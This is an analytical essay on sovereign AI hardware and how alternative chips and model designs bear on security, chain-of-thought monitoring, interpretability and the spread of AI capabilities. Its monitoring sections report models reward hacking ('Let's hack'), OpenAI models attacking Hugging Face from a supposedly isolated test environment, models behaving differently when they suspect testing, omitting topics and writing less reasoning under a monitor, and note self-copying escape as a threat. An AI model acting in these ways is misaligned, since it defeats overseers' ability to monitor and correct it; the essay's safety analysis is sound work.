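Bernardo Kastrup, who founded the chip company Euclyd, argues that Europe needs hardware it can "audit, certify and trust". *Europe’s sovereign AI future doesn’t need cutting-edge chip manufacturing* (Kastrup, 2026) links this to controlling how AI models are trained. Kastrup has a commercial interest in this view, but many officials share it, and it is partly right. A government that has a chip's design files can look for mistakes and deliberate weaknesses, test the circuits itself and choose who holds the signing keys, but it can rarely do any of this with an Nvidia chip.

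An open standard adds less than people often claim. RISC-V is a public list of the instructions a processor must be able to execute, but a company can follow it and keep its entire chip design secret, just as it can write secret software in a public programming language. Open circuit designs reveal more. OpenTitan and Caliptra, for example, publish the design of the small security processor that checks a chip's software and protects its keys. Experts can then examine the part that attestation depends on, although the accelerator around it may remain secret.

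Even a completely open design doesn't prove that the foundry built the chip as published. Someone at the factory or an outside contractor could add a small Trojan circuit, or sabotage the chip without adding any circuit. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a study in which slightly changing the thickness of an insulating layer in magnetic memory made a network misread particular handwritten digits while reading most others normally. Comparing the chip's circuit pattern with the published design would not reveal this change.

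Buyers can cut open a few finished chips and compare them with the design. One chip is enough to reveal a change to the master pattern that the factory uses for every chip, but a random sample from a large order would probably miss a change made only to, say, 50 chips meant for a defence ministry. The comparison requires design files, so a home-designed chip is easier to audit than a foreign one. Europe would still have to trust foreign manufacturers, however, because Samsung makes its Europa chip and TSMC makes its Rhea1.

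### Variety protects services better than secrets

If every important system uses the same chip, one flaw can affect all of them. Suppose each chip design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw coming to light in a given year. A country that uses one design has a 10% chance each year of a flaw affecting all its important systems. If it divides them among four independent designs, the chance that flaws affect all of them in the same year falls to 0.01%.

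However, the chance that at least one fails rises to 34%. A public service can accept that, because three-quarters of its machines keep running when one design fails. But if a company runs the same confidential model on all four designs, a thief needs only one of them to fail. As elsiejang1 puts it, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that runs them. Variety therefore suits a national fallback that runs a published model much better than it suits Anthropic, which uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

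The four designs are also less independent than the arithmetic requires. They may share Arm's circuits, a TSMC factory, an operating system or a model, and a flaw in anything they share would affect them all.

Using a variety of chips also helps when a foundry can't be trusted. An operator can run a sample of questions on chips from two factories and compare the answers. A Trojan that alters answers on a Samsung chip is unlikely to be duplicated exactly on a TSMC chip, so the answers would differ. The comparison works best if both chips are digital, because noise in analog chips could hide a small manipulation. It would not reveal a Trojan that leaks data without changing any answers.

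### Models that nobody can copy or change

Taalas's chips, which store a model's weights permanently in their wiring, are in some ways the easiest to check. The type of chip identifies the model, so an inspector doesn't need a fingerprint of the weights. A hacker can't replace the weights over a network. To copy them from a chip, a thief would probably have to take it apart and read its wiring under a microscope. But the weights could also be stolen from the chip layout that the company has to send to the foundry.

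Operators can still change the behaviour of a model wired into a chip by adding small sets of extra weights, which could correct some faults but could also undo safety training. They can also put a filter around the model, as Anthropic did after the jailbreak of Fable 5. These patches may not be enough for a deeper fault, such as a hidden tendency to deceive. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a new model into a chip, and the operator would then have to replace every installed chip. Until that was done, the operator would have to keep using a model it knew was faulty or switch the service off.

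Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has described a more radical version called mortal computation. A model would learn on one analog device and come to depend on that device's quirks. Its weights would be useless on any other device, so the model would die with the hardware. Hinton's motive was to save energy, but the idea also has a safety argument behind it. Nobody could steal such a model by downloading a file, and the model couldn't escape by copying itself to another computer. A thief who could ask it enough questions might still train an imitation on its answers.

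Mortal computation would also take away one of the most useful features of digital AI for safety research. Developers can copy a digital model exactly, try thousands of attacks on the copies and expect the results to apply to every copy. They can also save a version and go back to it if later training goes wrong. With mortal models, each device would need its own tests. Suppose a manufacturer makes 10,000 devices and tests 300 of them without finding a dangerous one. It can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are dangerous, but that could still mean nearly 100 dangerous devices. A device that kept learning after its test might also change, and someone who controlled its inputs could teach it bad behaviour.

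Today's analog chips have a mild form of this problem. Developers train the model digitally and then program it into the cells, so they have a master copy, but each chip stores it with slightly different errors. Before these chips handle sensitive work, their makers should measure how much safety test results vary from chip to chip, as well as the average loss of accuracy.

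## Are new model designs harder to understand and monitor?

Some new model designs would be harder to monitor, especially those that let a model reason at length without writing anything down. This risk comes from changing the model, not from the chip itself. An ordinary transformer on an analog grid or a photonic processor still writes its reasoning in words, and researchers can study the original weights on a GPU. However, some chips give developers a reason to change the model.

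Safety work currently relies on three features of language models. They write a chain of thought that people and programs can read. Nearly all of them are transformers, so a tool for studying the internal activity of one usually works on others. And their weights normally stay fixed after release, so earlier test results still apply.

### Why models write their reasoning down

A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. It can also block the model's next action or alert a person. The reasoning is often frank, and some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI thinks its monitor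 would probably have caught them if it had been running.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), a paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". It also explains why transformers have to write out intermediate results in long calculations. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, say 60. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but never back down to an earlier layer. To start another calculation from a result in the top layer, the model has to write that result as a token and read it back in. A calculation that needs 600 layers of work in sequence therefore has to pass through written text several times.

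The transformer's design forces a model to write out long reasoning as text. People can usually understand that text because models learn to write from human language, but this isn't guaranteed. Korbak and colleagues think the worst harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of a data centre, probably require long reasoning, though they call this an open question. A model can also write harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part happens inside its layers.

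They call the opportunity fragile because ordinary training could spoil it. If developers reward only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they reward reasoning that is short or looks acceptable, the model may learn to leave things out. Even training that scores only the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. These problems can all occur in a standard transformer. A new architecture is a separate threat because it could remove the model's need to write out its reasoning.

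### Reasoning in internal states

One way to remove that need is to skip the step in which the model chooses a word. In 2024 Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained the small model GPT-2 to feed its final list of internal numbers straight back in as the next input. This "continuous thought" scored 34.1% on grade-school maths, against 42.9% for written reasoning. On a logic test that required exploring several possible routes, it scored 97.0% against 77.5%. A list of numbers can represent several routes at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one as it does when it chooses a word.

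Another way is to use a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, which sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes each token. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) describes a Google result from 2025 in which a model that repeated a few layers did nearly as well on a range of reasoning tasks as one that ran the same total number of layers without repeating any.

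Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish their models' opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of steps a model can carry out without writing anything readable. The table gives simplified figures for models with 60 layers.

| Design | How a top-layer result gets back to the bottom | Longest hidden chain |
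|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | As written text | 60 layers |
| State-space model or linear attention | As written text | About 60 layers |
| Looped transformer that runs 20 of its layers 10 times | Loops of 20 layers inside the model | 240 layers |
| Continuous thought with 100 internal steps | As a list of numbers, 100 times | About 6,000 layers |

The running summary that state-space models carry from token to token doesn't make them more dangerous than the table suggests. Each layer has its own summary and mostly updates it by adding, so the summary can't return a top-layer result to the bottom. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that models such as Mamba face much the same limit on step-by-step computation as transformers. The limit disappears if the update is more complicated than addition. A spiking neuron that resets after each spike has such an update, so in theory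 a large network of them could reason for a long time out of sight, though no spiking language model has come close to doing so.

It is less clear how well text diffusion models, the kind that copes best with analog noise, can be monitored. They don't have to write from left to right, so they may settle on an answer before they finish the reasoning meant to lead to it. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) found that up to 97% of answers to a set of maths problems were already correct halfway through generation. The researchers wanted to save time, not to study monitoring, but their result suggests that some of the finished reasoning may be justification after the fact. A monitor could also read the half-finished drafts, which would partly make up for this.

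### Why monitoring is already getting harder

On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

The institute measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions,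 so the result doesn't show how often models do it.

Some models also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In 96% of the runs in one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

The jump in unwritten maths might require a new architecture, but omitting a topic, noticing a test and writing less under observation don't. Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if this was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist,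 Jakub Pachocki, agreed that monitoring was "trending in a negative direction", but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Astra*).

Pachocki also said that Astra has at most twice the depth of GPT-4. If so, its hidden chain is no longer than that of an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers as GPT-4, which is far short of continuous thought. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, offers a simpler explanation for the shorter reasoning, that a better model makes fewer mistakes and so backtracks less. This is plausible, but a monitor has less to read whatever the cause. Google DeepMind also describes its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors. Davies and Bearman wrote in November that nobody had confirmed latent reasoning in any frontier model.

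The evidence therefore suggests that training and growing ability are the main causes so far, and that design may have contributed in one model. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing Astra's depth and letting outsiders check it. Many of the experts interviewed for Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might loop their models many more times. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already advised developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to count lost monitorability as a significant drawback of such designs.

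Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models directly to be monitorable worked, even when their reasoning had already become less informative. It is not yet known whether the gains last through further training or hold up when a model tries to evade the monitor.

### How a chip can influence the choice

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more inference, but fast inference chips could make that affordable. Taalas's first chip would generate 5,000 tokens of reasoning in a third of a second, so its users would have little reason to want shorter reasoning.

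A slow chip creates the opposite incentive. The same reasoning could take 13 minutes on one of Axelera's Europa chips, so a developer with such hardware would be tempted to reward shorter reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect less informative reasoning in future.

Looping suits some alternative chips especially well. The looped model in the example above is 240 layers deep but needs memory for only 60. On Groq's chips, which are fast but short of memory, an ordinary model with 240 similar layers would need about four times as many chips. Chips with weights fixed in their wiring are also short of space. If they became common, their owners would have a good commercial reason to prefer looped models. This is a prediction based on the hardware, and developers have not reported it, but hardware has influenced which designs succeed before, an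 effect known as the hardware lottery.

### Studying a model from the inside

Researchers can also look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity. These interpretability methods would matter more if models stopped writing down their reasoning. Researchers developed most of them for transformers but have also tried them on small models with other designs in several experiments.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another model that keeps a running summary.

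- The tuned lens translates each layer's activity into the word the model would choose at that point.
- Steering records the difference in activity between, say, honest and dishonest answers, then adds that difference to change the model's behaviour.
- A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one fact from the activity. The researchers used probes on models that they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared, to see whether the right answer was still detectable inside.

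Most of this worked, and using the running summary improved some of the results.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) looked for where Mamba stores facts. As in transformers, the middle layers mattered most when the model processed the last token of the subject's name, and the researchers could insert a new fact with a small edit to the weights. Tracing how information flows between words needed more adaptation, because researchers can block one word's attention to another in a transformer, but Mamba mixes earlier words together in a summary.

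Wang and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba with a transformer by breaking down each model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Most features had a close match in the other model. Both models also used similar mechanisms to continue a repeated phrase, but Mamba stored information about each token one position later than expected. A researcher who didn't know this could look in the wrong place, so even a method that carries over well needs checking on each new design.

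Looped models have been harder to read. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (2025), Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results inside a looped model with 3.5 billion weights as it did arithmetic. They found little sign of a readable sequence of steps, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Continuous thought is sometimes easier to read. In one problem that required 3 × 3 × 60, Hao and colleagues could decode the first internal step as both 180 (3 × 60) and 9 (3 × 3). But their model, GPT-2, is tiny, and a large model might combine hundreds of possibilities in one step.

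These experiments are fairly encouraging for the hedge, because state-space models and linear attention save the most on long texts, and most of the transformer tools still seem usable on them. But the experiments don't show that the tools are good enough. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), an AISI report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, finds that companies are starting to use simple probes in products, but that the more advanced methods aren't mature enough for broad safety-critical use on any design.

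A government that runs an open-weight model can at least read all of its raw reasoning and record the activity of every layer, while customers of closed models usually see only a summary of the reasoning, or none. A ministry that stored Kimi K3 as a fallback could therefore examine it more closely than a more capable American model.

### Tests of a model that keeps learning

A safety test covers only the weights that the tester examined. Some neuromorphic chips, including Intel's Loihi 2, can change their weights during use. This helps a robot adapt to a new building or a worn joint without contacting a data centre, but after a month of learning the robot is running a model that nobody has tested.

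Even small changes to a model can weaken its safety training. In 2023 Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Further training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though by less. The experiment used conventional training on a transformer, but it is reasonable to infer that learning on a chip could have a similar effect, because new learning can overwrite old learning in any neural network, including what it learned in safety training.

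*On the next generation for neuromorphic computing and neuromorphic AI* (2026) argues that more brain-like systems may develop individual blind spots and "transient mindsets". If so, a device could pass a test in the morning and fail it in the afternoon, and two devices of the same model could fail on different questions. This argument is still theoretical, and the neuromorphic language models built so far have mostly been trained on conventional hardware and then run with fixed weights.

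Retesting every device each time it learns would take a lot of time. If an agency has 500 devices that learn every day, and a full test takes two hours on each, it would need 1,000 hours of testing a day, the equivalent of 42 devices running tests around the clock. A quicker approach is to have each device update a separate copy of its weights, run a short test before the new copy goes live, and return to the last approved version if the test fails. This works well on digital chips but less well on analog ones, which can't restore their weights exactly. If the agency knew which parts of the network control dangerous actions, it could also prevent learning in those parts.

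Continual learning doesn't require an unusual chip, since a company could update an ordinary transformer on GPUs every night. A system can also change its behaviour without changing its weights. For example, today's agents often keep text notes between sessions, which an overseer can read. Taylor warns that future systems may store memories as lists of numbers instead, which would make it much harder to find out what an agent had learned, and from whom.

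### The case that some designs are easier to check

A small, specialised model may be much easier to test than a general one. Suppose a tax office uses a model that can only sort letters into ten categories. It can't write malware or persuade anyone, whatever happens inside it. If it sorts 3,000 randomly chosen letters without a mistake, the office can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong, as long as future letters resemble the sample. No comparable calculation covers a chatbot that can receive any request. This is a strong argument for using specialised models where they are good enough, and they also suit modest hardware. But a country that wants its fallback to write software or answer open-ended questions will still need a general model, which is harder to test.

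CETaS expects progress to come from combining approaches, and one long-standing combination joins a neural network to explicit rules. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025) note that rule-based systems can show each step behind a conclusion and allow formal verification. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, a language model suggests extra lines to draw on a diagram, and a rule-based program derives the consequences. It solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems in 2024, and a reader can check every step of its proofs without understanding the neural network.

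However, geometry has exact rules. Nobody can write comparable rules for giving fair advice or not deceiving a user, so in most applications the neural part would still make the important decisions. Jensen and colleagues add that translating a network's activity into explicit symbols is hard, and that researchers haven't found a general way to combine the two.

Advocates of spiking and other sparse designs argue that a network is easier to follow when fewer of its parts are active. The best evidence comes from models trained on ordinary chips. In 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The part of the network responsible for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark correctly, was about a sixteenth the size of its equivalent in a normal model, and the researchers could often explain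 it connection by connection.

Spiking activity may still be hard to trace. Gao and colleagues removed connections permanently, while a spiking network may keep all its connections and use different ones from moment to moment. The timing of the spikes may also carry information, which gives a researcher more to decode.

Sparse models are also very inefficient on GPUs, which process numbers in blocks and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues estimated that theirs needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as normal models of the same ability. A chip that skips zeros, as Loihi 2 does, might avoid much of that extra computing, in which case unusual hardware would make models easier to understand. This is speculative for now, because the method has worked only on models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights.

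## Is the world safer if more countries can build and run advanced AI?

If alternative chips and model designs worked well as a hedge, more developers would be deciding how carefully to test and monitor their models. Whether this makes the world safer depends mainly on what the new developers can do. A country that runs published models on its own chips protects itself against being cut off and adds almost nothing to what AI can do in the world. A much cheaper way to train frontier models would let many more groups build dangerous systems, and this would be hard to reverse. People arguing about "sovereign AI" often conflate these two cases.

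### The case for spreading capacity

The main argument for letting more countries build and run advanced AI is that a company or state that got far enough ahead could gain military and political power that nobody else could check. This could be as hard to reverse as any accident. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and a shortage of chips or money may well slow them down first.

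Other countries have little influence over advanced AI while their access to it depends on Washington and Beijing. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that export controls would lose much of their force if computing became abundant. A small ally would welcome that, but it would weaken controls that others rely on for safety.

Spreading capacity also keeps services running when a supplier fails. The June 2026 directive was a failure with a political cause, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that suppliers could also fail for commercial reasons. They describe the frontier companies as fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings, so a loss of investor confidence could cause some of them to close or change owners.

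The technology companies that opposed limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026 also made a security argument. They said defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models and the closed developers compete with those models.

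More governments could also test models for themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national testing programme, including staff training, costs tens of millions of dollars a year. The programme needs skilled people and enough hardware to run a model, but not the ability to train one. The US and Chinese governments might find it harder to dismiss a test result from Japan or France as the work of a rival.

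### The case against

Suppose each frontier developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident that year is about 5% with five developers and 26% with 30. Deliberate decisions have a similar problem, which the philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. If 29 developers withhold models that could help someone design a pathogen but one publishes such a model, that help is still available. Agreements also get harder, because five developers form 10 pairs that have to trust each other and 30 form 435.

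More competitors can also make each developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first transformative AI and finds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Cheap computing might add to the danger in this way, because it removes one of the leaders' main advantages. A company two years ahead can stop for three months to fix a problem and keep its lead, but a company with six rivals a few weeks behind may feel that it can't stop. However, a handful of companies are already racing, so keeping AI concentrated doesn't prevent this pressure.

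New developers would also have less experience. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. OpenAI had years of practice and a large safety staff, so a new national laboratory would probably make worse mistakes at first. Woodward and Rogoyski rightly draw the more hopeful lesson that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model, but few people are good at it, and the richest companies can outbid a national laboratory for them. Each new developer also gives spies another place to steal model weights.

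Spreading AI among states doesn't necessarily spread it among the people who live in them. A government with its own chips and models can use them to watch its citizens without relying on a foreign supplier that could refuse to help.

Much of the disagreement is about whether defence can keep up with attack. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect the largest developers to encounter dangerous abilities first, giving them a chance to build defences before those abilities spread. This could work for software, where a stronger model can find a flaw and one patch protects everyone who installs it. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that even a better model doesn't help the defender. Someone mainly worried about cyberattacks or abuse of power can therefore reasonably want more countries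 to have advanced AI, while those most worried about engineered pandemics have good reason to oppose it.

### What Kimi K3 can do in a cyberattack

Open-weight models already give many groups some of these abilities. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3 on two kinds of task in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

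One benchmark measured how well models could turn known flaws in the Chrome software that runs web pages' code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models reached it for an average of 20.

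The other task was the simulated attack on a company network that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. But nobody was defending the simulated network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a path through it. A well-run real network would be considerably harder to attack.

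Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Better safeguards would help less on an open-weight model than on a closed one, because users can remove them and the developer can't recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models before Kimi K3 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. The shorter gap gives defenders with access to the best closed models less time to find and fix weaknesses before open-weight models catch up.

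A government that stores Kimi K3 barely changes the risk of an attack, since an attacker doesn't need the government's copy or its chips. At the price given in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), renting 64 H100s, the smallest number of accelerators Moonshot recommends, would cost about $175 an hour.

The test also supports the argument for more testing capacity. The evaluators could run only some of their tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, so its overall cyber score is based on one benchmark and is less certain than the other models' scores. A government with the weights and enough of its own machines could run the full set.

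### If a frontier training run cost $70,000

A much cheaper way to train models would matter far more than another copy of an existing model. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates the price of a 10^26 FLOP training run, the usual starting point. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes 34.7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $69 million, or $104 million with an allowance for bugs and failed attempts. If hardware became 1,000 times cheaper, which is ARIA's target, the $69 million would fall to $69,000.

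The starting figure is still about right. At October 2026 prices, the same H100 hours would cost $95 million, or $123 million at the median advertised rate. Using Nvidia's newer B200 would bring the cost down to roughly $57 million. It is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists it at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. Training in 16-bit numbers would double any of these figures.

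Frontier training runs now exceed 10^26 FLOP. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI data showing that the cost of the most expensive run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. A thousandfold reduction would bring the cost of a $500 million run down to $500,000.

The $70,000 figure assumes that everything in the rental price gets 1,000 times cheaper, including electricity and buildings. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre. If rents followed costs and only the servers became 1,000 times cheaper, the run would still cost about $28 million. With servers and cooling, each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the run uses nearly 49 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $5 million at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The new hardware would therefore also have to use about a thousandth of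 the energy.

People and data cost money too. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that accelerators account for half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff for a quarter to half. Suppose a project spends $70 million on computing, $35 million on staff, and $12 million on data and everything else. If computing became 1,000 times cheaper, the total would fall by about 60%, from $117 million to $47 million. Most universities and criminal groups still couldn't afford that.

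This correction can overstate the entry price, though. A newcomer can copy published methods, and AI systems will probably take over more of the staff's work. Cheap computing also makes up for a lack of skill. An expert team plans a $70 million run carefully because it can't afford to repeat it, but at $70,000 a run, a mediocre team with $7 million could try 100 times and keep the best result. A realistic entry price is therefore between $70,000 and $47 million, and will probably fall over time.

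ARIA has also changed its target. In an archived funding call, it aimed to cut the hardware cost of training large models, but it now describes its aim as cutting the cost of running large-scale AI. A chip that only runs models wouldn't make the $70,000 training run possible, but it would make existing models much cheaper to misuse. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2. At a thousandth of the price, it would cost less than five cents. An attacker can make up for an unreliable model by trying many times. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

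### Why the largest developers would buy more

When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use so much more of it that total spending rises. Economists call this a rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

AI computing has followed the same pattern. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, yet OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, has become more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis reports that contracts usually ranged from $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025 and from $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, when H100s available without a long contract had sold out.

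Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper computing: more developers can reach a given level of ability (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same money (the performance effect). At Clark's price, a small developer with $7 million for a training run can afford 10^25 FLOP, and a large one with $700 million can afford 10^27. If computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper, they can afford 10^28 and 10^30, so the large developer still has 100 times as much.

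Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 10^27 FLOP. Before the change, only the large developer could reach that level. Afterwards, the small developer can go well past it, and so can anyone else with $700,000. Cheaper hardware can therefore spread dangerous abilities without making the leaders any less dominant. This is a serious problem for people who support cheaper hardware mainly as a way to share power.

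Pilz and colleagues describe one important exception. On some tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, improving a model beyond a certain point hardly matters. Smaller developers can catch up completely on these tasks, which probably include much of a government's office work. On tasks where developers compete directly, such as finding a software flaw before an attacker does, even a small lead can matter a lot.

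### When costs fall suddenly

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Pilz and colleagues report that the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these trends make training about four times cheaper each year, so a thousandfold reduction takes about five years. A new chip that was 1,000 times cheaper would add five years of progress at once. A chip that was ten times cheaper is much more plausible, and would still add a substantial 20 months or so.

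Such a jump wouldn't need any new ideas about AI. Developers already have training methods that they can't afford to use at a larger scale, and could run them on the new chips. Algorithms would keep improving as well. ARIA (2025) wants its hardware to multiply such gains or to open up new kinds of algorithm. If the gains multiply, a tenfold gain in hardware and a threefold gain in algorithms would make training 30 times cheaper.

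Laws and safeguards would take longer to adjust. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would cover more companies than its drafters expected, because a training run of that size cost only about $7 million. If the price fell to $7,000, thousands of university groups could cross the threshold, and regulators couldn't examine them all. The number of very large models is already rising quickly without new hardware. Epoch AI counts Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first notable model above 10^26 FLOP, and on recent trends expects around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

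If adoption were gradual, the leading developers would reach each new level of ability first. Government testers could then see what the models do, software companies could fix the weaknesses the models find, and legislators could replace a threshold that no longer worked. Manufacturing normally slows adoption somewhat, because a new chip takes time to produce in volume and the largest customers tend to buy the first batches. But the delay might be short for a far more powerful chip. If one new chip did the work of 1,000 GPUs, a factory could double the world's output of AI computing by making one for every 1,000 GPUs sold.

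The early months would also be the easiest time to act, while one company and one factory controlled the supply. A government that had paid for the research could require the company to sell the chips in stages and let safety testers use them first. ARIA's tests of complete systems could give some warning. None of the unusual chips built so far has trained a large language model, so a sudden jump in training isn't imminent. A sudden drop in the cost of running models is more likely, because several companies are close to selling hardware designed to run them.

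### Which hedges add the most risk

The table gives a rough ranking by how much each hedge would add to what people around the world can do with AI.

| Hedge | What it would add | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Running published models on domestic chips | Almost nothing, since anyone can already download them | Low |
| Adapting published models for national use | Better local models, and more people who know how to change a model's safeguards | Low |
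| Training mid-sized models on a national or shared cluster | New models well behind the frontier | Low to moderate |
| Much cheaper inference chips, sold worldwide | Far more use of existing models, including by attackers | Moderate |
| Decentralised training close to the frontier | Capable new models from groups that no government can easily stop | High |
| A far cheaper way to train frontier models | Many new frontier developers, and stronger models from the existing ones | Highest |

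The low-risk options also provide most of what a government needs in an emergency. They keep hospitals and ministries running after a cutoff, and they give officials models to test. They do much less to reduce the concentration of power. Training models jointly with allies would do more, at moderate risk, as long as the partners also paid for safety staff and let each other inspect the work.

A country that relies on open-weight models has a strong interest in developers continuing to publish them. If testers found that the next Kimi model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, governments that depend on these releases might be slow to support withholding its weights. They could reduce this conflict of interest by arranging in advance to get newer models under agreed security conditions, so that they wouldn't need public releases to keep their fallback up to date.
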